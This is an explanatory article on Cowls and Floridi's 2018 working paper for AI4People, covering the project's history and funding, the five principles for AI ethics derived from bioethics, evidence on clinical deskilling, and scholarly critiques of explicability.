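# Cowls and Floridi's "Prolegomena" (2018) and the AI4People Ethical Framework

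## The paper, its authors and the AI4People project

*Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), by Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi, is a 14-page working paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Cowls and Floridi dated it 19 June 2018, and it appeared on 14 July on SSRN, an online repository where researchers can post papers that have not been published in a journal. Prolegomena are preliminary remarks, in this case to a white paper that AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, issued in November 2018 as its "Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society". Most of the June paper's text reappeared in that framework.

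The text of the June paper, like its title, suggests that it belonged to a larger project. Cowls and Floridi mention AI4People once, at the start of their section on principles, without explaining what it is. In the same paragraph they refer to "our recommendations", though the paper contains none. In a footnote to *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis in three of their sections was also available in the June paper. They cited it as *Prolegomena to a White Paper on Recommendations for the Ethics of AI*, but with the same SSRN number, so the paper may have been renamed. Cowls and Floridi also recorded retrieving several web sources on 20 June, a day after the date on the paper, so that date is not quite exact.

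In 2018 Floridi was Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information at the University of Oxford and directed its Digital Ethics Lab; he has since moved to Yale. He works on what he calls digital ethics, the study of moral problems that arise from data, algorithms and the practices of the people who use them. Cowls worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Besides writing the June paper, both men worked with AI4People's Scientific Committee, the group of 12 experts behind the published framework. Floridi chaired the committee, and Cowls was its rapporteur, the person who writes up a committee's work.

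### What AI4People was for, and who took part

Atomium – European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy (Atomium-EISMD), a Brussels think tank, launched AI4People at a meeting in the European Parliament on 20 February 2018. It described the forum as Europe's first on the social impact of AI, and said AI4People would draft ethical guidelines to help policymakers but leave new regulations to others. On an early web page, it listed the project's goals as identifying the core values for an ethical framework, designing that framework for Europe, and recommending measures to put it into practice.

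Atomium-EISMD's case for a European effort was partly commercial. People in Europe, China and the United States were discussing the ethics of AI in different terms, which is awkward for a multinational company that wants one policy across borders. Atomium-EISMD suggested that principles with European roots that people elsewhere could also interpret would be "very beneficial to industry". More than 50 delegates from companies and civil society organisations joined the discussion at the launch. The speakers included Roberto Viola, head of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The Commission was then preparing its own AI strategy, which it published that April with an ethical and legal framework as one of its three pillars.

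Atomium introduced the Scientific Committee as leading experts from academia and civil society. This was mostly right, but three of the twelve members gave industry affiliations in the published framework: Monica Beltrametti at the internet company Naver, Francesca Rossi at IBM Research (and the University of Padova), and Patrice Chazerand at Digital Europe, a trade association for technology companies. Another member, Robert Madelin, had run DG Connect before Viola. Most of the others were academics, in fields that included law, computer science and bioethics (Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich).

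### Who paid

Atomium funded the project, according to the University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, an account of Floridi's influence that the university submitted to a national assessment of British research. Floridi and colleagues thanked Atomium for its "generous support" and the project's partners for feedback. A later account by Atomium-EISMD lists as early supporters both Atomium and a group of founding members that included Audi, Elsevier, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa SanPaolo, Johnson & Johnson, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook in 2018). None of these accounts gives a figure for anyone's contribution or separates money from other kinds of help.

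Fujitsu Laboratories of Europe became a founding partner of AI4People in the spring of 2018, as Financial IT reported in *Fujitsu gets involved in Social and Ethical Impact of AI* (2018). Its chief executive, Adel Rouz, explained the decision by calling the forum "an important conduit for exploring and influencing" the making of an ethical framework. Audi, which also joined, had known Floridi for some time as one of the outside experts in a network the company had built to discuss AI, autonomous driving and the future of work.

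Floridi also had corporate funding of his own. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls acknowledged support for Floridi's work from Facebook, Google and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Cowls held a doctoral studentship from the Alan Turing Institute. In the framework published a year earlier, Floridi had acknowledged only Atomium and the research council. The June paper has no acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether Facebook and Google were already supporting him when he and Cowls wrote it.

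None of this is evidence that a sponsor shaped the June paper, and the committee took sole responsibility for the contents of the published framework. The connection matters mainly for the argument that organisations benefit from acting ethically, because some of the organisations with most to gain from that conclusion were founding members of the forum.

### From launch to publication

Sources close to AI4People give different dates for its launch. The University of Oxford said it was established in June 2017. Floridi's college, Exeter, gave the date as November 2017 in its 13 March announcement, *Exeter Fellow Professor Luciano Floridi appointed chair of the Scientific Committee* (2018), as did Atomium-EISMD on its early web page. *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, 2019), the white-paper version of the framework, has almost the same sentence as that web page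 about a launch "with a three year roadmap", but gives the date as February 2018.

A planning timetable from Atomium-EISMD partly reconciles the two later dates, since it set November 2017 for settling a working agenda and 20 February 2018 for the public kick-off. June 2017 is harder to place. Atomium-EISMD traces the idea to a 2017 meeting between Floridi and its president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, at the institute's summit on the future of the internet, and the university may have meant that meeting. The same account lists the former British prime minister Tony Blair among the initiators, although Atomium's launch notice did not mention him.

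Atomium-EISMD planned to gather the forum's members in Brussels in June 2018 and ask for their comments on a first draft of the ethical framework. (Its other timetable placed the meeting in Oxford.) The June paper may have been part of that draft or a by-product of it, since it dates from the same month and contains a stray reference to "our recommendations". But the paper makes no recommendations, and Atomium had always meant the framework to include them, so it would have been odd to circulate the paper as the draft itself. Cowls and Floridi did not call it the draft, nor did the committee when it cited the paper in November.

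Atomium first announced a concluding summit for October, then for 5 and 6 November. It took place at the European Parliament on 6 and 7 November, according to COCIR (2018), a trade association for medical technology. More than 200 delegates came. According to Atomium-EISMD's *Towards a Good AI Society*, Blair gave the opening keynote and Floridi presented the results of AI4People's first year, a white paper with 20 policy proposals. *Minds and Machines* received the manuscript of the white paper on 28 October, accepted it on 2 November, before the summit, and published it online on 26 November.

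A single Atomium-EISMD web page gives two dates for the presentation to Parliament, November 2018 and December 2018. November is better supported, because the paragraph that gives the December date names Floridi, Baracchi Bonvicini and Blair as the presenters, and both Floridi and Blair spoke at the November summit. December may come from the paper's planned publication date in the journal, since a preprint of *AI4People* (2018) by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, on Atomium's letterhead, is headed "Forthcoming in Minds and Machines, December 2018".

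### Four principles from medicine

Cowls and Floridi took most of their ethical vocabulary from bioethics, the branch of ethics that deals with medicine and the life sciences. Many bioethicists work from four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's own decisions) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Cowls and Floridi cite the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress for these principles, which they set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the four. Each principle binds a doctor unless it conflicts with another, and then the doctor has to weigh them in the case at hand.

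Suppose a surgeon advises a patient with a badly infected leg to have it amputated. Beneficence is a reason to operate, since the operation may save her life. Non-maleficence is a reason to hesitate, because she will lose the leg and could die in surgery, and it requires the surgeon to look first for a less damaging treatment. Autonomy means the decision is hers, so the surgeon may not operate if she understands the consequences and refuses. Justice applies to deciding who gets the one free bed in intensive care if three patients need it.

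The case also shows why bioethicists distinguish the first two principles, although Cowls and Floridi remark that doing only good and doing no harm can seem logically equivalent. A surgeon who amputates does the patient both good and harm, while a stranger who walks past the hospital does her neither.

Illness itself can undermine a patient's autonomy. If the infection makes the patient delirious, she can no longer decide in her own interest and someone else has to decide for her. Cowls and Floridi describe this lack of mental capacity as the most common way patients lose their autonomy, and stress that the loss is involuntary. They connect justice in medicine with the distribution of resources, such as places on an experimental treatment or access to ordinary healthcare.

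### A crowded field, and the plan of the paper

By mid-2018, as Cowls and Floridi observed, "many organisations" had already published principles for AI. They chose five sets to compare, all published between January 2017 and April 2018. These came from a conference at Asilomar in California, a Canadian university, an engineers' association, an advisory group of the European Commission and a committee of the House of Lords. Cowls and Floridi thought that writing a sixth set would risk redundancy.

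Floridi and Cowls put the worry more sharply a year later, in the 2019 article, where they described a "glut of initiatives", each with its own statement of principles, values or tenets. They argued that most of these statements are superfluous if they agree, and that people drafting laws or standards will not know which to follow if they differ. The worst outcome would be a "market for principles", in which companies and other interested parties shop for the set that suits them. This is a clearer motive for the June paper than the one they stated at the time. A synthesis that covers every reputable list leaves less room for shopping, as long as it keeps each list's demands.

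The June paper has three main parts. Cowls and Floridi begin with four opportunities that AI offers society, pair each with a risk, and add what society loses by using AI too little. In a much shorter part, they argue that an ethical approach gives organisations a "dual advantage" because it helps them find opportunities that the public will accept and avoid expensive mistakes. In the longest part, they compare the five declarations and group 44 principles under the four from bioethics and a new one, explicability, which requires both that people can understand how an AI system works and that somebody answers for it. They close by offering the five principles as a framework for laws, policies and codes of practice, and by calling for research on how governments, companies, civil society and universities might write these together.

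## How the paper frames the benefits and dangers of AI

Cowls and Floridi take it as settled that AI will have a major impact on society. They see the open questions as who will feel that impact, how, where and when, since the answers determine what governance a society needs. They discuss the "how" at length and the rest much less. Most of the benefits and dangers they describe affect an undifferentiated "we", and they don't point out until their later section on principles that a small fraction of humanity is designing the technology for almost everyone else.

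### Four opportunities, each with a risk

Cowls and Floridi count four opportunities because they see four fundamental points in human dignity and flourishing. They neither argue for this list nor cite a source for it. Two of the points, what people can do and what they can achieve, differ only slightly, mainly in whether individuals or a whole society act with AI's help.

| Question | Opportunity | Paired risk |
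|---|---|---|
| Who we can become | Human self-realisation | Devaluing human skills |
| What we can do | Human agency | Removing human responsibility |
| What we can achieve | Societal capabilities | Reducing human control |
| How we can interact | Societal cohesion | Eroding human self-determination |

By self-realisation they mean people's ability to develop their own interests, talents and projects. Their example is the washing machine, which freed people, particularly women, from domestic drudgery. AI might take over other chores and leave more time for culture, company or interesting work. The danger is that AI could devalue old skills so quickly that people lose jobs that gave them self-esteem and social standing as well as an income. Society also becomes more vulnerable if experts in fields such as medical diagnosis or aviation lose their skills, because an AI system may malfunction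 or come under attack.

On agency, Cowls and Floridi compare AI to engines because it lets people do more, better and faster. The risk is that nobody takes responsibility for the results, partly because of a "black box" mentality, the belief that AI systems are beyond human understanding and so beyond control. They mention automated decisions about parole and credit, and deaths caused by autonomous vehicles. They deny that people must lose whatever agency they give to machines. They think well-designed AI could strengthen systems in which many people's actions add up to something morally good, such as peer-to-peer lending.

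AI could also increase what a society can achieve, for instance by helping to cure diseases or run transport more efficiently. But people may hand over decisions that they should supervise, and then no longer be able to monitor the system or correct the harm it does. Cowls and Floridi add that such harms could accumulate as machines take on more functions. They return to this worry in their principle of autonomy.

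Cowls and Floridi use climate change as their example of cohesion. They suggest that societies may soon have to choose between engineering the climate and engineering themselves to cut emissions, and that an algorithmic system could help with the latter. They call this "self-nudging" and liken it to a dieter's decision not to buy chocolate. The corresponding risk is that AI changes people's behaviour in ways they did not choose, to suit the routines that make automation work. The chocolate comparison understates how similar the opportunity is to the risk, because a dieter restrains only himself, whereas a society that adopts a nudging system will include people who opposed it and did not choose to be nudged.

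### Use, underuse, overuse and misuse

Cowls and Floridi also sort the possible outcomes of AI by how people use it. Use creates the opportunities. Underuse has an opportunity cost, because a society forgoes some of AI's benefits for what they call "broadly" the wrong reasons, such as fear or ignorance. The society might regulate too heavily, invest too little, or turn against AI as the public turned against genetically modified crops. Harm comes from inadvertent overuse and from deliberate misuse, which can range from email scams to cyber-warfare. Fear of overuse or misuse may also lead people to underuse AI.

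Breast screening looks like an example of good use, though not one that Cowls and Floridi give. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%.

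Suppose a health service screening 100,000 women refuses the system because patients distrust machines. That would be underuse, and on the trial's figures the service would miss about 140 cancers that screening could have found. It would be overuse if radiologists began to accept the AI's readings without checking them. In some of the smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. An insurer that secretly used the scans to raise premiums would be misusing the technology.

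However, the Swedish researchers did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer. If most of the additional 140 cancers were overdiagnosed, the health service that refused the system may have been right, and the one that adopted it may have been overusing AI. The scheme provides no way to determine which service made the right choice.

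This is a general problem, because Cowls and Floridi assume from the start that using AI is "synonymous with good innovation and positive applications". Floridi and colleagues kept this assumption in the November framework. If use is good by definition, it is trivially true that a society should use AI and avoid underusing or overusing it, just as it is trivially true that a person should eat neither too much nor too little.

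The treatment of regulation is lopsided for a similar reason. They list "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" as a cause of underuse. Nobody favours heavy-handed regulation, but a company can describe almost any rule that way, and they offer no test for telling a heavy-handed rule from a strict but justified one. Their causes of misuse include misaligned incentives, geopolitics, greed and malice, but not weak regulation. They are not hostile to regulation in general, and later in the paper they call for accessible "mechanisms of regulation and redress".

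Cowls and Floridi give deliberate misuse less attention than its place in their scheme would suggest. They discuss it before the four opportunities, but apart from a brief mention of adversarial attacks, the four risks paired with those opportunities mostly arise when people mean well. This is a gap because deliberate misuse needs different remedies from the risks of well-intentioned use. Better information might help a radiologist who relies too much on AI, but it will not stop someone who uses AI to commit fraud.

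The best defence of the scheme is that it sorts questions and was not meant to settle them. In particular, it prompts people to ask what they lose by not using AI, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody sees the missing benefits. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar who sat on AI4People's committee, has since taken up this question for health care. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* (Pagallo, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) lists causes of underuse that include doctors' worries about legal liability, complicated procurement rules and poor infrastructure. It defines the opportunity cost of not using AI as the gains in productivity and quality that AI would bring, minus the price of buying and maintaining it.

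They have no estimate of that cost, and describe work on it as "in its infancy". The figures they cite are for health care in general, such as 15 cents in opportunity costs for every dollar spent on reimbursing outpatient visits in the United States. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an online discussion of a later book by Floridi, Pagallo suggested that underusing technology in health might cost Italy 1% to 2% of its GDP. Floridi welcomed the emphasis on underuse, but replied that researchers still need methods for measuring it. The defence is fair, but without such methods, whether a country is underusing AI remains a matter of judgement. Any estimate would also have to subtract the harm from AI, including lost skills.

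### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

Cowls and Floridi warned about deskilling in diagnosis but cited no evidence for it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues later tested for it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot bowel polyps at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the centres used AI on some days and not on others.

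The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the fall is large and happened quickly, among doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubted that real skill could disappear in three months. He also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.

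Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different patients without being much busier overall. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest falls were at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, a pattern that could be partly chance.

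Another of their results is harder to explain by a loss of skill alone. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, either the loss of skill was big enough to cancel the AI's help, or something else had changed, such as the patients.

A newer study from Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before and 30.0% after. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could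 easily explain. The study also has weaknesses. Doctors judged polyp size by eye, some of the less experienced ones did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had more than a year to improve anyway.

The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. The Polish study is closer to the situation Cowls and Floridi feared, in which AI fails after people have come to depend on it. But the Polish doctors could see whether the AI was on, and neither study tested a sudden breakdown or an attack.

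In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed in an emergency lapse. The group recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Replying to them and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said that they had designed the Polish study to generate hypotheses and that the field needed rigorous trials. The warning about deskilling is plausible on the evidence so far, but nobody has shown how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

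### The dual advantage

After discussing what society could gain and lose from AI, Cowls and Floridi consider what an organisation gains from ethics. They argue that obeying the law is necessary but far from sufficient, just as "playing according to the rules" is not the same as playing well enough to win. Ethics, in their view, adds the dual advantage of acceptable opportunities and fewer costly mistakes. It should also reduce underuse of AI, because an organisation that is less afraid of mistakes will pass up fewer good options.

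The comparison supports only part of this claim. Keeping to the rules does not win a game, but skill usually does, and a team can win cynically without breaking a rule. Showing that a company needs ethics to win would require evidence that the public notices unethical behaviour and punishes it.

Cowls and Floridi partly concede this when they say that the dual advantage works only where there is public trust and clear responsibility. People will accept AI if they find the benefits meaningful and believe that someone can prevent the risks, limit them or compensate for them, for example through insurance. That depends on public engagement, openness about how AI works, and ways to seek redress. One company cannot create these conditions alone. If it spends heavily on openness, its competitors share in the resulting trust, and a scandal at a careless competitor can destroy that trust for everyone.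 These problems support the case for common rules at least as much as the case for voluntary ethics.

Floridi's *Soft Ethics* (2018), a letter published in *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 June, makes the same argument in nearly the same words, but limits the dual advantage to "soft ethics", which means doing more than the law requires without trying to change the law. Floridi thought soft ethics appropriate only where regulation is already morally sound, which in practice meant the European Union. Elsewhere he wanted "hard ethics", which shapes or challenges laws, citing China, Russia and North Korea, as well as American policy on net neutrality. *Prolegomena* omits these limits. Without them, a company in a country with bad laws could do slightly more than those laws require and use the argument to call that ethical.

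Cowls and Floridi conclude that the dual advantage "amply justifies the expense" of engagement, openness and letting people contest decisions, but they give no figures for the expense or the benefit. In his letter, Floridi gave one example of a costly mistake, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, and wrote that "those who spend more spend less". One scandal is weak support for that claim, since many companies spend little on ethics and never have a scandal.

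Better evidence would come from following similar companies for several years, some with a serious ethics process and some without, and comparing what they spent with what they lost to fines, withdrawn products and lost customers. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that profitable companies can afford to spend more on ethics. A large company could avoid this problem by introducing ethical review in some divisions before others, choosing the order at random. It would also need to track the projects that reviewers rejected and find out whether competitors who went ahead with similar ones regretted it.

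## How five declarations became five principles

The dual advantage gives an organisation a reason to behave ethically but doesn't specify what ethical behaviour involves. For that, Cowls and Floridi compared five declarations. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, drew up the Asilomar AI Principles with people who attended a conference in California in January 2017. The University of Montreal announced its Declaration for Responsible AI that November, and in December the engineers' association IEEE published the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, with contributions from 250 people. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, issued a statement, and in April a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for an AI code.

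### Counting to 44

Cowls and Floridi found 44 principles in these declarations but did not publish a full breakdown. They left out five of Asilomar's 23 principles, those on "research issues", because these concern the practicalities of developing AI. That leaves 18, so the other four declarations must supply 26.

The House of Lords committee and IEEE each supply five principles. Explore AI Ethics (2017) lists IEEE's as human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. According to its website, the Montreal Declaration had seven values in its preliminary text (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility) and has ten principles in its final one. Cowls and Floridi used the text as it stood on 1 May 2018, when it was still open for comments, so seven is the right figure. That leaves nine for the EGE.

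The table gives the wording or theme that they cite from each declaration under each of their five principles.

| Principle | Asilomar | Montreal | IEEE | EGE | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Common good | Well-being of all sentient creatures | Human well-being | Dignity, sustainability | Common good |
| Non-maleficence | Privacy, arms race, caution about future capabilities | Privacy, working against risks | Privacy (as a human right), misuse | Privacy, responsibility | Privacy |
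| Autonomy | Humans choose what to delegate | Human autonomy, control of machines | None cited | Freedom to set one's own norms | No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive |
| Justice | Shared benefit and prosperity | Ending discrimination | None cited | Equal access, solidarity | Flourishing alongside AI |
| Explicability | Transparency | None cited | Transparency, accountability | Accountability | Intelligibility |

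A single row can contain quite different demands. An AI system that let a farmer keep more chickens in the same shed might satisfy the House of Lords committee, which asks for "the benefit of humanity", but would probably not satisfy the Montreal group, which wants AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Cowls and Floridi, who call the differences "subtle", find three aims under justice: correcting past wrongs, sharing benefits and preventing new harms.

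They also claim that the five principles capture the meaning of each of the 44. Democracy is a problem for this claim, because it is one of Montreal's seven values and the June paper does not mention it. It might belong under autonomy, as a people's power to govern itself, or under justice, but a person can control every decision she delegates to a machine and receive a fair share of the benefits without having a vote.

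### How far do the declarations agree?

Cowls and Floridi report "an impressive degree of coherence and overlap". They refer readers to a forthcoming paper for why they chose these five declarations and how they sorted the contents. By the 2019 article, Floridi and Cowls had added a sixth declaration, which raised the total to 47 principles. In that article they gave three criteria for inclusion. A declaration had to be less than three years old, deal with AI's impact on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation with many stakeholders and at least national scope. They acknowledged that every declaration came from a Western liberal democracy or an initiative with global scope, and said that the framework would benefit from other perspectives, notably China's.

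These criteria make agreement more likely. When many groups negotiate a text, they tend to settle on broad terms that nobody objects to, and broad terms overlap easily. The criteria also exclude lists that a single company wrote for itself. The 2019 article still gives no coding method, so readers cannot tell whether two people sorted the principles independently and compared their results, the usual check on this kind of work.

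The omission matters because some of the entries are debatable. A table in the 2019 article credits IEEE with only three of the five principles. The missing two are evidently autonomy and justice, because Floridi and Cowls name four other documents as the ones that state autonomy, and they quote IEEE under every remaining heading except justice. But IEEE's list begins with human rights, which Cowls and Floridi had used only as a source for privacy. Human rights usually include personal freedom and equal treatment, so another reader could reasonably have credited IEEE with all five.

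Cowls and Floridi say that all five declarations call for people to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them, but they quote nothing from the Montreal declaration to support this. Neither does the 2019 article, although its table includes Montreal as a source for explicability. The obvious supporting evidence would be Montreal's values of knowledge and responsibility, but Cowls and Floridi had already used responsibility under non-maleficence. Their evidence for the EGE also changes, from "accountability" in June 2018 to "transparency" a year later. The extent of the declarations' agreement therefore depends partly on who sorts their principles, though none of this shows that they disagree.

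A much larger survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found less agreement. No principle appeared in all 84 sets of guidelines they collected. (Vayena had been a member of AI4People's committee.) Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence, which Cowls and Floridi had thought "perhaps the easiest to observe", appeared in only 41 and autonomy in 34, so two of the four bioethics principles were missing from more than half of the documents.

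Part of the gap arises because Jobin and colleagues counted dignity (13 documents) and sustainability (14) separately, whereas Cowls and Floridi put both under beneficence. Merging the three would raise beneficence to between 41 and 68 documents, depending on how much they overlap. The survey supports including explicability, since transparency was the most common principle. But it is not an independent test, because its 84 documents include all five declarations and AI4People's own framework. It also shares some of the declarations' geographical bias. The United States and Britain produced over a third of the documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own.

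Jobin and colleagues found that documents that share a principle often differ on what it means, why it matters, who it applies to and how to carry it out. For instance, some call for larger and more diverse datasets to make AI less biased, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Any synthesis that considers only the names of principles will miss such conflicts.

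### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, questioned the comparison with medicine itself. He worked at the same two institutes as Cowls. He argued that medicine has four things that AI development lacks, and that principles do little without them:

- a common aim, the patient's health, with a duty to put her interests first
- a long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct
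- tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases
- legal and professional means of holding practitioners to account

A surgeon deciding whether to amputate a patient's leg to save her life can draw on all of these, but a developer weighing fairness to borrowers against a bank's profits must decide largely alone what fairness means, and her employer's first duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt notes that people can sincerely hold conflicting views of fairness and discover the conflict only when someone tries to build a system. Agreeing that a system should be fair therefore does not justify any particular design.

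Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation protects patients from these pressures, while AI had no comparable unified framework. This is a fair reply, but it credits regulation with much of what he first attributed to professional solidarity, and a legislature can regulate AI without waiting for developers to become a profession. He accepts that the use of principles would count as a success if AI ethics led to such a framework.

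Cowls and Floridi can accept most of this. They offer their principles as "ethical guardrails" for more concrete rules, and never suggest that developers could apply them unaided. The criticism applies more strongly to companies that publish principles hoping to avoid regulation. But it weakens the remark that the bioethics principles "adapt surprisingly well" to AI. The June paper shows only that the declarations fit under the four headings, not that the headings would guide a developer as they guide a doctor.

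### Deciding what to delegate

Of the four borrowed principles, autonomy changes the most when applied to AI instead of medicine. Patients lose their autonomy involuntarily, whereas people who use AI willingly hand over decisions. Cowls and Floridi therefore look for a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate. They call their solution "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-or-delegate" model.

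Under the principle of autonomy, people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate the others where something else, such as efficiency, matters more than control, but they must be able to reverse any delegation, as a pilot does when she switches off the autopilot. Machine autonomy must therefore remain limited so that human autonomy can be restored.

Cowls and Floridi require that people can override a delegation "in principle", but the value of that power depends on their skill. A pilot who has not flown by hand for years has the right to take over, but she also has good reason not to. Cowls and Floridi's earlier worry about deskilling applies here, although they do not make the connection.

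The model also works better for the people who delegate than for those affected by the results. When a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, the bank has chosen to delegate and can reverse that decision, but the applicant had no say in it. Although autonomy in medicine protects the patient, here it mainly protects the bank, whose role is closer to the doctor's. Cowls and Floridi recognise that people do not have equal power to make such decisions, and leave the problem to the principle of justice.

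### Patient or doctor?

Their case for explicability starts from the same problem. They ask whether humans are the patient who receives the "treatment" of AI, the doctor who prescribes it, or both. They answer that it depends on who "we" are, since the few people who design AI are in a different position from everyone else. They call the need to settle this question the "core justification" for a new principle.

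Patients have always depended on doctors who know more than they do, and bioethicists dealt with this through informed consent, which they derive from autonomy. That gap in knowledge is therefore not enough to justify adding explicability as a fifth principle. AI may differ from medicine because the person in the doctor's position can also lack the knowledge. A surgeon generally understands the operation she recommends, but a loan officer may have no better idea than the applicant why the system refused the loan.

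The argument depends on the second step, in which Cowls and Floridi claim that the other four principles require explicability. To know whether AI is doing good or harm, people must understand its effects. To decide whether to delegate a decision, they must know how AI would act in their place. And if something goes badly wrong, justice requires that someone answer for it, which requires some understanding of why it happened. These reasons would apply whether humans were like patients, doctors or both in relation to AI.

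The dependence is weakest for beneficence and non-maleficence, because people can often find out what a thing does without knowing how it works. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for instance, did not depend on knowing how the software read a scan. Still, a system's results can mislead anyone who does not look inside it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model had learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true, but only because doctors had given them especially aggressive treatment in intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home. A careful trial might also have exposed the error, though some patients might have died as a result.

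The link is stronger for justice, since an applicant who does not know why the bank refused him can hardly contest the refusal. Even so, one half of explicability, accountability, is possible without the other, intelligibility. A law could make banks compensate people for wrongful refusals whether or not anyone could explain them, and this might lead banks to seek intelligibility for themselves.

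### Does AI need to explain itself?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to demand that children be "explicable" in general. A bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but no explanation is needed when a system flags a suspicious card payment that the customer can simply confirm.

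A general requirement could also lead to deaths. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He says the software cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have had to spot anyway. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for cardiac arrest if the software stays silent.

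Limiting the principle to important decisions would meet much of this objection, and Floridi and colleagues did so in the November framework, in a recommendation about "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that a list of decisions that need explaining would have nothing to do with AI. But lawmakers may have good reason to single out AI if it makes unexplained decisions much more common, even if the duty to explain also applies to decisions made without it.

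The "catch" in his title is a dilemma. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. A bank, for example, may consider a loan applicant's debts but not her race. But if the bank already knows the acceptable reasons, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. The dilemma fails if people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones and weight each correctly. Loan officers can surely do this, so they could use machine learning to find the weights and still reject a decision based on race.

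Other critics accept the duties but deny that a fifth principle is needed. Frank Ursin and two colleagues, writing about radiology, derived the duties from the original four principles. They argue that preventing harm requires systems that doctors can oversee, autonomy requires doctors to inform their patients, and justice requires that patients be able to appeal. This is a problem for Cowls and Floridi because they justify explicability by arguing that it serves the other principles.

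*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that a principle need not state an ultimate value. In the early form of the bioethics approach, principles occupied a middle level between moral theories and practical decisions, and their authority came from the fact that people with different theories could accept them. Explicability fits this description. It also has a precedent in the "mutuality principle", which the philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005 to help doctors avoid conflicts among the other four principles. The reply justifies calling explicability a principle, but the label matters less than either side suggests. A hospital would owe its patients the same explanations under four principles as under five, and a separate heading mainly makes those explanations harder to forget.

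### Who should get the explanation, and is it true?

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, made the principle more precise by treating explicability as a duty that holds in morally significant cases unless a stronger consideration outweighs it, as Beauchamp and Childress do with their four principles. For example, a diagnostic system might be accurate enough to be worth using without an explanation, or an emergency might leave no time for one.

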